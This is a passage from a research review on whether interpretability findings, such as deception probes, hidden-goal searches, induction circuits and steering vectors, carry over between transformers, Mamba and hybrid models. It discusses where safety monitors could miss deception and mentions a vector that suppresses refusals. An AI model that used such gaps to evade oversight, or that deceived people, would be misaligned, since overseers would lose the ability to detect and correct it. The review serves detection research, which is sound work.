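In the adding example, the map was linear, meaning that it only multiplied the units by constants and added the results. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

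1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition explains how this is possible. If the activations identify the input uniquely, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and select activations that lead to the right output. The small adding network does not meet this condition, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same h₁ and h₂. No map could make it pass a test for adding y and z first, since y + z is 5 in one case and 4 in the other. But large networks seem to lose very little information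 about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly meet the second condition before training.

To test whether such a map can be found in practice, and not only proved to exist, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a flexible non-linear map matched models of every size to the algorithm with 100% accuracy even when the models were untrained, with random weights.

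The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, but they were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also have been performing part of the task themselves.

Flexible maps can also erase evidence about location. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. The variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones when the researchers used linear maps, but easy to find in every layer when they used non-linear maps. The exception to the non-linear maps' general success was an algorithm that copied the first item, which scored about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their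 non-linear map was too small for it.

Philosophers know this problem from an older debate about computers. Putnam once suggested that a physical system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that both occur in the same order. In 1988 he argued that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a program passes through states A, B and C, and a stone warming in the sun passes through three temperatures. Anyone can pair the temperatures with the states, and by this condition the stone then runs the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, using the example of a wall that runs a word processor.

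In the 1990s, Chalmers replied that a system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. The stone fails this requirement because the pairing does not specify what the stone would have done if the program had received a different input. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues amounts to a stronger triviality argument. The theorem's maps get the causal relations right, including what would have happened under other inputs, and still fit any algorithm to any suitable network.

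Banning complicated maps would not solve everything. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried two algorithms, searching only groups of the network's own units. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both achieved perfect scores, in 159 different ways in total.

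This is the same function as in the deception example. If the inputs were T and D, the second algorithm, unlike the first, would have a variable that was on only when the model passed off a false claim as true. If both algorithms scored perfectly, a researcher could not tell whether the model computes with a representation of that lie.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. A researcher could, at least in principle, use each mapping between an algorithm and the network to produce all the effects that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such mapping explains what the network does. A good explanation should help people predict how the network will behave on untested inputs or after further training.

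They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite similar evidence from language models, where researchers who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables could better predict whether a model would still answer correctly after a change to the question, such as giving a price in Turkish lira.

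The flexible maps do badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. But such maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so how strict the requirement is depends on how different the new inputs are. For a deception test, new sentences would be a weak check, and a new kind of situation would be a better one, such as moving from quiz answers to reports about a failed software test.

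This answer is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify a role once and use it everywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that causal role is not enough for a good explanation. Researchers also need to know how the system works and learns, and the right limits on the map may differ between kinds of system and between tasks. If transformers and Mamba need different limits, researchers have to find the right ones for Mamba before they can interpret a pass or a fail there. They would then have to redevelop part of the test for each architecture.

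There is already some reason to expect this. Most interpretability work allows only linear maps, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. But in 2024 Róbert Csordás, Geiger and two colleagues found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences. Those networks encode a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A restriction to linear maps that suits transformers might therefore be wrong for a network that has to store a whole sequence in one hidden state.

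A researcher who allowed only linear maps might miss a hidden goal that a network encodes nonlinearly, and wrongly report that the network was safe. If the researcher allowed any map, they could find the same goal even in a network with random weights. Goals are particularly easy to find in this loose sense because any system's behaviour perfectly serves at least one goal, that of behaving in exactly that way.

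Developers could reduce this risk by also running the whole search on an untrained copy of the new network. If the untrained copy also appeared to have the goal, finding it in the trained network would be very weak evidence that the trained network has it. This control would not help with goals that the map missed.

Another option is to require explanations to match the network more closely. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs. Requiring this kind of faithfulness would exclude many contrived mappings. But the more closely an explanation follows one model's layers, the less of it is likely to apply to a model that divides the computation differently.

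### Starting afresh with every network

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that a theory of which findings generalize would be valuable even if software could find the circuits in any new model within hours and researchers no longer had to extrapolate from older ones. Such a theory would explain what makes two models alike, and having one would be a sign of scientific progress. Researchers with automated results from many models would also need a vocabulary for describing how those models are similar and different.

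Both replies support generalization as a scientific aim, so a developer who only wants to know whether the next model is safe could ignore them. The bigger problem for that developer is that automated analysis also depends on generalization. Software that searches a new model for deception needs a criterion for recognizing it, and the evidence that the criterion works comes from earlier models. Automation makes the test easier to apply but doesn't show that it is still valid for the new model.

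The critics who worry that dangerous behaviour could survive a change of substrate propose a more ambitious use of automation, which they call live theory. They think existing safety research faces a trade-off, because methods that depend on one substrate may fail on the next, while theories general enough for every substrate leave out details that matter in practice. For example, as a list gets longer, the time that quicksort and mergesort take to sort it grows at the same rate in theory. But quicksort makes better use of a processor's cache, which is about 300 times faster to access than main memory. Working out such details for each kind of machine takes programmers a lot of skilled labour.

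Under live theory, AI would do that work. The critics compare this to having a language model write each recipient a different email from one description of what the sender wants, instead of inserting names into a fixed template. Researchers would write down an informal insight about deception or power-seeking, and AI would develop it into definitions and mathematics suited to a transformer, Mamba or some later design. The results would not have to be versions of a single formula. As a precedent, the critics cite an economics paper that explains inflation as a conflict over relative prices and works out the idea in several different models.

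AI can already turn informal mathematics into proofs that software can check, so producing these translations may be easier than checking them. How to check them remains an open question. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about deceptive states in Mamba follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe deception. If the versions for Llama and Mamba share no formula, researchers also can't derive one from the other and compare. And a capable translator might find a match even where the model has no such state, just as a flexible map can fit an algorithm to a network with random weights. To find out whether a translation has identified deception, researchers would need cases in which they already knew that a Mamba model was deceiving someone, and they would need those same cases to train a new probe.

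## Do features and circuits recur when the architecture changes?

How much of a test researchers have to rebuild for a new architecture depends on what it shares with earlier ones. Several groups have looked for the same features and circuits in transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids of the two, mostly on simple tasks such as recalling a word from earlier in a text.

### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

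Trott points out that calling two circuits "the same" could mean that they correspond in any of five ways:

1. Function: they do the same job.
2. Position: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
3. Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
4. Relations: their parts connect to other parts in the same way, as when one kind of attention head always feeds another.
5. Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

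Trott considers only the first strictly necessary and found that the others can vary independently. The study tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token, measuring the average share of attention each head gives to the token just before the current one. It covered four sizes of the transformer Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints during training.

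In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had read roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and ended up attending more strongly to the previous token. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two different sizes. Their position was much less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the seed had changed.

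Someone who has found such a head in one Pythia run can roughly predict when it will appear in another, but not where it will be. Trott measured only what the heads attend to and did not test whether they affect the model's predictions. Mamba has no attention heads, so comparisons with it must rely on the other kinds of correspondence, especially function and relations.

### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

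In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made the first close comparison of a transformer's features with Mamba's. They used two small models, the transformer Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million. Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the main difference between them was architecture.

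Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of every layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. For every Pythia feature i, they searched Mamba for the feature j with the most similar record:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(uⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢτⱼ).

Here vᵢ and uⱼ are the strengths of the two features on a token, μᵢ and νⱼ are their averages, σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations, and E is the average over all tokens. A score of 1 means the two features rise and fall in proportion. Suppose a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature fire on the same two tokens out of six, with strengths 4 and 2 in Pythia but 2 and 4 in Mamba. Their correlation is only 0.71, even though they respond to the same tokens.

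The average best match between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. That number means little without something to compare it with, so Wang and colleagues ran two controls:

| What changed | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders, trained again on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| The Pythia model's random seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture, from Pythia to Mamba | 0.74 |

Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect match with Pythia. Of that gap, 0.19 arises because training an autoencoder twice on the same network gives somewhat different features. Training Pythia from a new seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. The 0.02 may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidates for each match. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia model. A tenth showed larger differences,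 with some matching Mamba better and others matching the second Pythia model better.

Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity, however, when they correlated individual neurons in Pythia with their nearest equivalents in Mamba. The two networks therefore seem to share features but not to encode them in corresponding neurons, so a finding about neuron 300 in one does not apply to neuron 300 in the other.

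Matching features tended to appear at similar relative depths. A feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The depths did not line up exactly, because simple features take up a larger share of Mamba's layers. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent network, and got similar results with slightly lower scores.

The average match is good, but simple features matched better than complex ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from 1, for a feature that fires on a single token such as an opening bracket, to 5, for one that fires on a broad theme such as feelings of togetherness. Features with match scores close to 1 were mostly single-token features, while more complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with match scores below 0.2 usually had no identifiable meaning.

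Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia seeds, so architecture is probably not the main reason for the weaker match. The invented example suggests that the correlation may be low because two features for the same theme fire on the same passages but most strongly on different ones. It could also be low because the two networks divide up the theme differently. The correlation does not distinguish these cases, and the difference would matter a lot to anyone using the feature as an alarm.

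### A match rate of 99.98%

A comparison from September 2026 reports far stronger agreement. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, 99.98% of the features in the middle layer of Mamba align with a feature in a 70-million-parameter Pythia. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, which ignores how strongly features fire:

J = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires).

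The two features in the invented example would score a perfect 1. In the actual data, 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, the best matches for Mamba's features scored between 0.234 and 0.411. The paper counts any score above 0.35 as aligned, a cut-off that was chosen after the range of scores was known. Even for the best-matched pair in the study, at 0.411, 59% of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them.

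Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on a random fraction p of tokens will have a similarity of about

p / (2 − p).

If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, their expected score by chance is 0.005, and a score of 0.35 would be impressive. If they each fire on 55% of tokens, the expected score is 0.38, and the "aligned" features could be matching by chance. Pythia's larger dictionary raises chance scores further. The paper includes no chance baseline, but suggests random pairs of features as a next step. Without that baseline, the 99.98% shows only that nearly all the scores fell in a narrow band, which isn't evidence that the networks agree or disagree.

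The paper also describes one of the few features below the cut-off. In Mamba, it fired on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign titles, while its best match in Pythia fired only on line breaks after times in tables. The paper suggests that Mamba has to combine unrelated details because its hidden state has a fixed size. But Mamba's smaller dictionary could have caused this by itself.

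### How each network repeats a phrase

Researchers have to look at circuits to compare how networks compute. The best-studied one is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Mira Voss" and later "Mira", the circuit predicts "Voss".

In a small transformer, two attention heads can predict that "Voss" will follow "Mira" if "Mira Voss" appeared earlier in the text. At the position of "Voss", the first head stores the information that the previous token was "Mira". When "Mira" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses that information to attend to "Voss" and make it the likely next word. As Barez and colleagues explain, removing induction heads from a small attention-only model harms its ability to learn from its context. These heads also form abruptly in training, just as that ability improves. The mechanism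 is more complicated in larger models.

Mamba can continue such patterns too. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a method similar to the interchange intervention. They copied selected activations from a text with a different name into a run on the text with "Voss", and checked whether the score for "Voss" fell.

Moving the hidden state of layer 17, just before the second "Mira", lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. The effect was at most about 2 points for layer 20 and almost zero for most other layers. Wang and colleagues then traced how the name got into that state. Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution, which blends a token with the few tokens before it. In layer 17, the convolution combines "Mira" and "Voss", and the layer writes the pair into its hidden state. When "Mira" returns, the model reads the state and retrieves "Voss".

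Both networks therefore first join neighbouring words and later use one word to look up the other. The convolution does the job of the transformer's first head, and the hidden state does the job of the second. In Trott's terms, the circuits correspond in function and relations.

The transformer stores the pair at "Voss", but Mamba writes it into the state one token later. Moving the state's input at that later token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, whereas moving it at "Voss" changed the score by no more than 0.01. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a second task, in which the model works out who receives an object, and they don't know why it occurs. Anyone who relied on the transformer's circuit and checked Mamba only at "Voss" would have wrongly concluded that its hidden state played no part.

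This is better evidence than the matched features, because Wang and colleagues intervened on Mamba and saw its predictions change. But they compared the two circuits by eye, and induction is so simple and useful that it may be the easiest circuit to find in any language model.

### Larger models that mix attention and recurrence

Many recent open models are hybrids, in which most layers are recurrent and a few use attention. Researchers can therefore study both mechanisms in one network, and at much larger sizes. Michalak and Abreu (2025) proposed in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that only the attention layers of a hybrid retrieve information from earlier in the text. When they switched off the attention heads, retrieval failed and the recurrent layers did not compensate. Two papers from late 2026 attribute a larger role to the recurrent layers.

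Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied the hybrid families Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one of them. An attention layer finds the answer by comparing a query vector with the earlier tokens. They found that a block of recurrent layers just before it supplies most of what goes into that query. When they copied the block's output at the last token from one prompt to another with the same list but a different question, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first prompt's question at least 97% of the time.

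The Qwen3.5 and Granite families use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which update their states by different rules. Zeng and colleagues replaced one model's query-building block with the other's. They fitted linear maps to translate activations into and out of the transplanted block, and did not change either model's weights.

| Source of the block | Model that received it | Accuracy with no block | Accuracy with the new block |
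|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.46 |

As controls, they inserted either a plain linear map or the other model's block with its recurrent part switched off. Neither raised accuracy above 0.30, so the recurrent computation must have transferred in the three successful cases. The fourth case was harder because Granite4.0-7B splits the computation between two blocks with an attention layer in between, and the researchers transferred the blocks without that layer. They also tested the receiving model only partway through its layers, where the intact model scores 0.75, so that later layers could not compensate for a failed transfer.

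This is the most direct evidence that networks with different designs can share an algorithm, because a working part of one also worked inside the other. But the designs are fairly similar, since both compress earlier text into a fixed-size state and use attention for the final lookup. The result doesn't show that a part from a pure transformer would work in a pure Mamba.

Size also changed the circuit. In Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides all the attention layers that look up the answer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single block could redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues had to copy the outputs of several. Removing the query-building blocks reduced accuracy to 0.06 in the smallest model but left it at 1.00 in the 27-billion-parameter one, which has other routes to the answer. Findings from the smallest Qwen3.5 therefore apply better to the smallest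 Granite than to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find Alice first to work out where the ball is. They tested twelve transformers and hybrids by copying the activations at the last token of one story into another story, where Alice was somewhere else. If the copied activations contain "Alice" and not yet "garden", the model should answer with Alice's location in the new story. They did this layer by layer to see where the model went from representing the name to representing the place. In all twelve models, the largest step in this change happened at a layer containing attention. In the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward to that attention layer.

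Some hybrids had a second route, through the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues rewrote the memory of those layers so that it placed Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" by between 1.3 and 2.7, although it usually did not change the model's top answer. A hybrid's design did not predict whether it had the second route. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had it, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which Nvidia had pruned and distilled it did not. A safety check that monitored only the attention layers would therefore be incomplete for the 9-billion-parameter model but perhaps adequate for the larger one.

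### Three accounts of the same networks

All these comparisons depend on researchers having described the circuits correctly, which is hard even in one network. According to the published account, GPT-2 small works out who received a gift by discarding any name that appears twice. That method should fail when both names appear twice. But in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that the model still gives the right name a higher probability about 89% of the time, using the same components with a few extra connections.

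The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on group operations provide a longer example. One task was to work out the result of two reorderings of five cards, one after the other. In their account, a network turns the reorderings a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is correct. Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in transformers and in perceptrons without attention, on seven different groups of operations. It looked like a good case of an algorithm that survives a change of architecture, although transformers tended to use fewer sets of matrices.

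Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same perceptrons on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one very simple case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, and they argued that neurons instead check facts about where individual cards end up.

Suppose the first reordering moves the top card to third place. That card will finish at the bottom only if the second reordering moves the card in third place to the bottom. A neuron can check this by giving each place a different number. It takes the number of the place where the first reordering puts the top card and subtracts the number of the place from which the second reordering takes the card it moves to the bottom. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of card and final place, are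 enough to identify the final order.

Much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the card-checking account equally well. The card-checking account also predicts that the neurons would work better if they output the absolute value of a negative number instead of zero, because outputting zero makes each neuron miss some of the mismatches. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the remaining error shrank.

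In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons have the properties described in both earlier papers, but that neither account explains how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller account and gave it an unusually strict test. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input. The new account yielded a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but proved nothing for about half. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be working by card-checking alone. The results were much the same, so the interventions had given only weak support to Stander's account.

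The 100 networks had the same design and task and differed only in their random starting weights. They all looked alike under the two earlier descriptions, but the more exact description fit only some of them. The claim that Mamba and transformers share an induction circuit rests on a description about as detailed as the earlier two, so a more exact one could also show differences between them.

Closer study can also show that the circuit a network learns is less arbitrary than it seemed. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explained the difference by showing that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first set and 100 for the second. With the right description of the circuits, someone could therefore partly predict which one a network will learn.

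### Abstract features such as deception

The Pythia and Mamba models in the study share training data and a tokenizer, which helps isolate the effect of architecture. This makes the results less useful for predicting what will happen when a company replaces its model, because the company will probably change the training data at the same time. The shared data and tokenizer also favour the features that matched best, since a feature that fires on one particular token is easy to find in any network that uses the same tokens. Such features, like bracket detectors, have little use in safety work.

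Deception is at the complex end of the scale. If a deception feature behaves like the other complex features, its best match in a new architecture might have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8. The match might not be much better if the old architecture were retrained from a different seed, so developers should worry about retraining as well as changing the architecture.

Even a high correlation between two features would not solve the disjunction problem. Wang and colleagues used ordinary web text, on which two features could correlate highly because both fire on fictional liars, even if only one also fires when the model itself is lying. Autoencoders may also fail to learn rare features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the features theirs missed might differ between architectures.

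The causal experiments avoid some of these problems but concern much simpler behaviour. Looking up "Voss" or "wood" has one right answer, and training rewards any network for finding it. The parts of deception that resemble these lookups, such as retrieving the true answer from a document, may well use circuits that recur across architectures. There is less reason to expect the decision to withhold that answer to work the same way across architectures, as is the case for goals in general. Researchers could test this by moving whatever seems to control the decision between networks of different designs, as Zeng and colleagues did with the query-building block.

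## Do probes for truth and deception work in another model?

A developer who replaces a model would ideally translate the old deception probe for the new model, because that requires no new examples of lying. Applying the probe unchanged is unlikely to work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it, where chance is 0.5. On trivia questions, probes scored about 0.97 in their own model and 0.48 in the other. The score rose to 0.94 when the probe's input was instead each activation's similarity to the same model's activations on 300 shared prompts. Most of the failure therefore came from mismatched coordinates,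 which a fitted map can also correct.

### How to carry a direction through a map

Steering vectors and probes need maps in opposite directions. To use model A's directions in model B, researchers therefore run both models on the same neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences, and fit two regressions:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

h_A ≈ N h_B + d

M and N are matrices, and c and d are constant offsets. The second map is not the exact inverse of the first, and no exact inverse exists if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

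A steering vector v is a change in activations. Adding v to A's activations h_A changes the first map's prediction for B's activations from M h_A + c to M h_A + Mv + c. The offset c cancels in the difference, so the vector to add in B is Mv.

The transpose of the second map's matrix N converts a probe w into Nᵀw. The map's offset d does not cancel here, so it adds the same amount, w·d, to every score. This doesn't change their ranking, but it can push scores over an alarm threshold.

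An invented example with two coordinates shows why the rules differ. In model A, the first coordinate a₁ records whether a statement is true and the second, a₂, records how formal it is. Model B stores truth in its first coordinate but stores the sum of truth and formality in its second:

b₁ = a₁, b₂ = a₁ + a₂

a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ − b₁

In A, the vector (1, 0) is both the truth probe and the steering vector for truth. The steering rule turns it into (1, 1). Adding this to B's activations raises truth by 1 without changing formality, b₂ − b₁. The probe rule leaves it as (1, 0), which reads b₁, the truth value.

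Swapping the two rules causes errors. Adding (1, 0) to B would raise truth by 1 but also lower formality by 1. Using (1, 1) as a probe would give each statement a score of b₁ + b₂. A true, casual statement with a = (1, 0) has b = (1, 1) and scores 2, while a false, formal one with a = (0, 3) has b = (0, 3) and scores 3, so the probe would rank the false statement as truer. The two rules give the same result only when the map is a pure rotation, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

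### Truthfulness and sentiment in three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a standard test built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They fitted the maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences with no labels for either concept, using each sentence both in full and cut in half.

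They also had to decide which direction to carry. The simplest choice is the mean difference Δμ, the average activations on true answers minus the average on false ones. But activations may also vary a lot along Δμ for reasons unrelated to truth, which makes it a noisy probe. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared a whole family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ measures how much activations vary among answers of the same kind and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a very large λ gives back Δμ. In every model the best probes had a fairly small λ, and the best steering vectors were closer to Δμ. The best truth probes steered only 21–64% as strongly as Δμ when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In Gemma, Δμ steered well even though its score as a truth probe was only 0.60.

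They therefore carried a corrected direction as the probe and Δμ as the steering vector, and compared each with the receiving model's own:

share kept by probe = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

share kept by steering = effect of carried vector / effect of own vector

Three models give six source–target pairs, so testing two concepts gives twelve cases. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance in all twelve. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. From Llama to Gemma, for example, the truth probe kept 89% and the steering vector kept 44%.

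Using the wrong rule was as harmful as the invented example suggests. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to transfer probes to Gemma, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, so some did worse than chance.

The contrast between probes and steering is less certain than "11 of 12" makes it sound. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak. By that rule, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. In one case the probe transferred strongly and steering weakly. In the remaining two, which carried sentiment vectors into Qwen, the probe and steering both transferred strongly. The twelve cases also reuse the same three models, so an oddity in Gemma would affect eight of them.

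The percentages also overstate how well probes transfer. The receiving models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, and near that ceiling a probe can lose a third of the separation between true and false answers and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, carried probes kept 65–79%, and they beat steering in nine cases instead of eleven. The maps may have caused some of the steering loss. They explained 48–70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral text but only 13–26% on the truthfulness questions. Armstrong and colleagues had a similar problem with refusal and solved it by including harmful and harmless instructions in the text they used to fit the map.

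The same pattern was clearer for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether it would fail to answer correctly in six attempts. Probes transferred to another model kept 89–96% of their performance, while transferred steering vectors kept only 30–79% of their effectiveness at making a model say it didn't know.

### Whether the maps crossed architectures

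Sadeghi and Becker present their experiment as a comparison of model families, but it also crossed architectures to some extent. Llama and Gemma are transformers, while Qwen3.5-9B is one of the hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied. It has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers (*dQwen3.5*, 2026). By the layer where Sadeghi and Becker probed Qwen, the text had passed through 12 recurrent layers and only 3 attention layers.

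If architecture were a serious obstacle, the cases that involve Qwen should have gone worse than those between Llama and Gemma. They mostly did not:

| Share kept | Into or out of Qwen | Between Llama and Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, probe | 81–89% | 89–91% |
| Truthfulness, steering | 53–69% | 44–62% |
| Sentiment, probe | 89–91% | 86–91% |
| Sentiment, steering | 65–93% | 70–72% |

Only the truth probe visibly lost performance, keeping 81–83% when transferred between Llama and Qwen. These results are good evidence that linear maps can carry simple concepts between a transformer and a mostly recurrent hybrid. But they cover only one hybrid, so we can't separate the effects of its design from those of its training.

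The result may not extend to a network without attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a later model of the same line, explains that the attention layers keep direct access to individual tokens, which a fixed-size memory can hardly reproduce. There is less evidence for purely recurrent models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied the output layers of Mamba and RWKV to their intermediate activations to see how early each model's answer became readable. As in transformers, the answer was unreadable for roughly the first three quarters of the layers and then appeared abruptly. That suggests looking at similar depths in both kinds of model, but the paper left steering in recurrent models to future work.

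### Disagreement over linear maps

Researchers mostly agree that linear maps can transfer probes and vectors between models in the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty that pushed each to undo the other. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate in the 160-million-parameter version as that model's own probe. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) moved a vector that suppresses refusals between Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In both directions, it worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector.

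A map between two models can be fitted without using their activations. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted one by matching the vectors that two models use to score 100,000 possible next tokens. The map transferred steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one.

These successes are uneven, however. When Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma reply in another European language, the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. A deception feature is presumably more like a subject-matter feature, so an average over many features is a poor guide to whether it would transfer.

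Researchers also disagree about how to carry a vector from one model to another. Chen and colleagues leave out the map's offset, while Bello and colleagues add it. The offset cancels when a vector represents a change in activations, so part of each vector that Bello and colleagues carried had nothing to do with refusal, though their results suggest that this did little harm.

The larger disagreement is over whether the map should be linear. Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues also transferred steering vectors in 2025, including between families. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team relied mainly on a non-linear autoencoder and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps (linear maps with an offset). One plausible reason for the difference is that Bello and colleagues worked within a single family, whose models share a tokenizer and similar training data. Sadeghi and Becker's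 steering losses also suggest that transfer between families is harder.

The text used to fit the map also matters. Bello and colleagues used general text and chats, and they report that Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data that defined the steering vectors. Using the same data should make transfer easier, but it also makes success harder to interpret. A flexible map fitted to both models' responses to, say, harmful requests can learn where the second model represents harm, which is close to finding a new vector from scratch. To use such a map for deception, a developer would need the new model's responses to deception prompts, which are much of the data that translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

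### A deception probe in three small models

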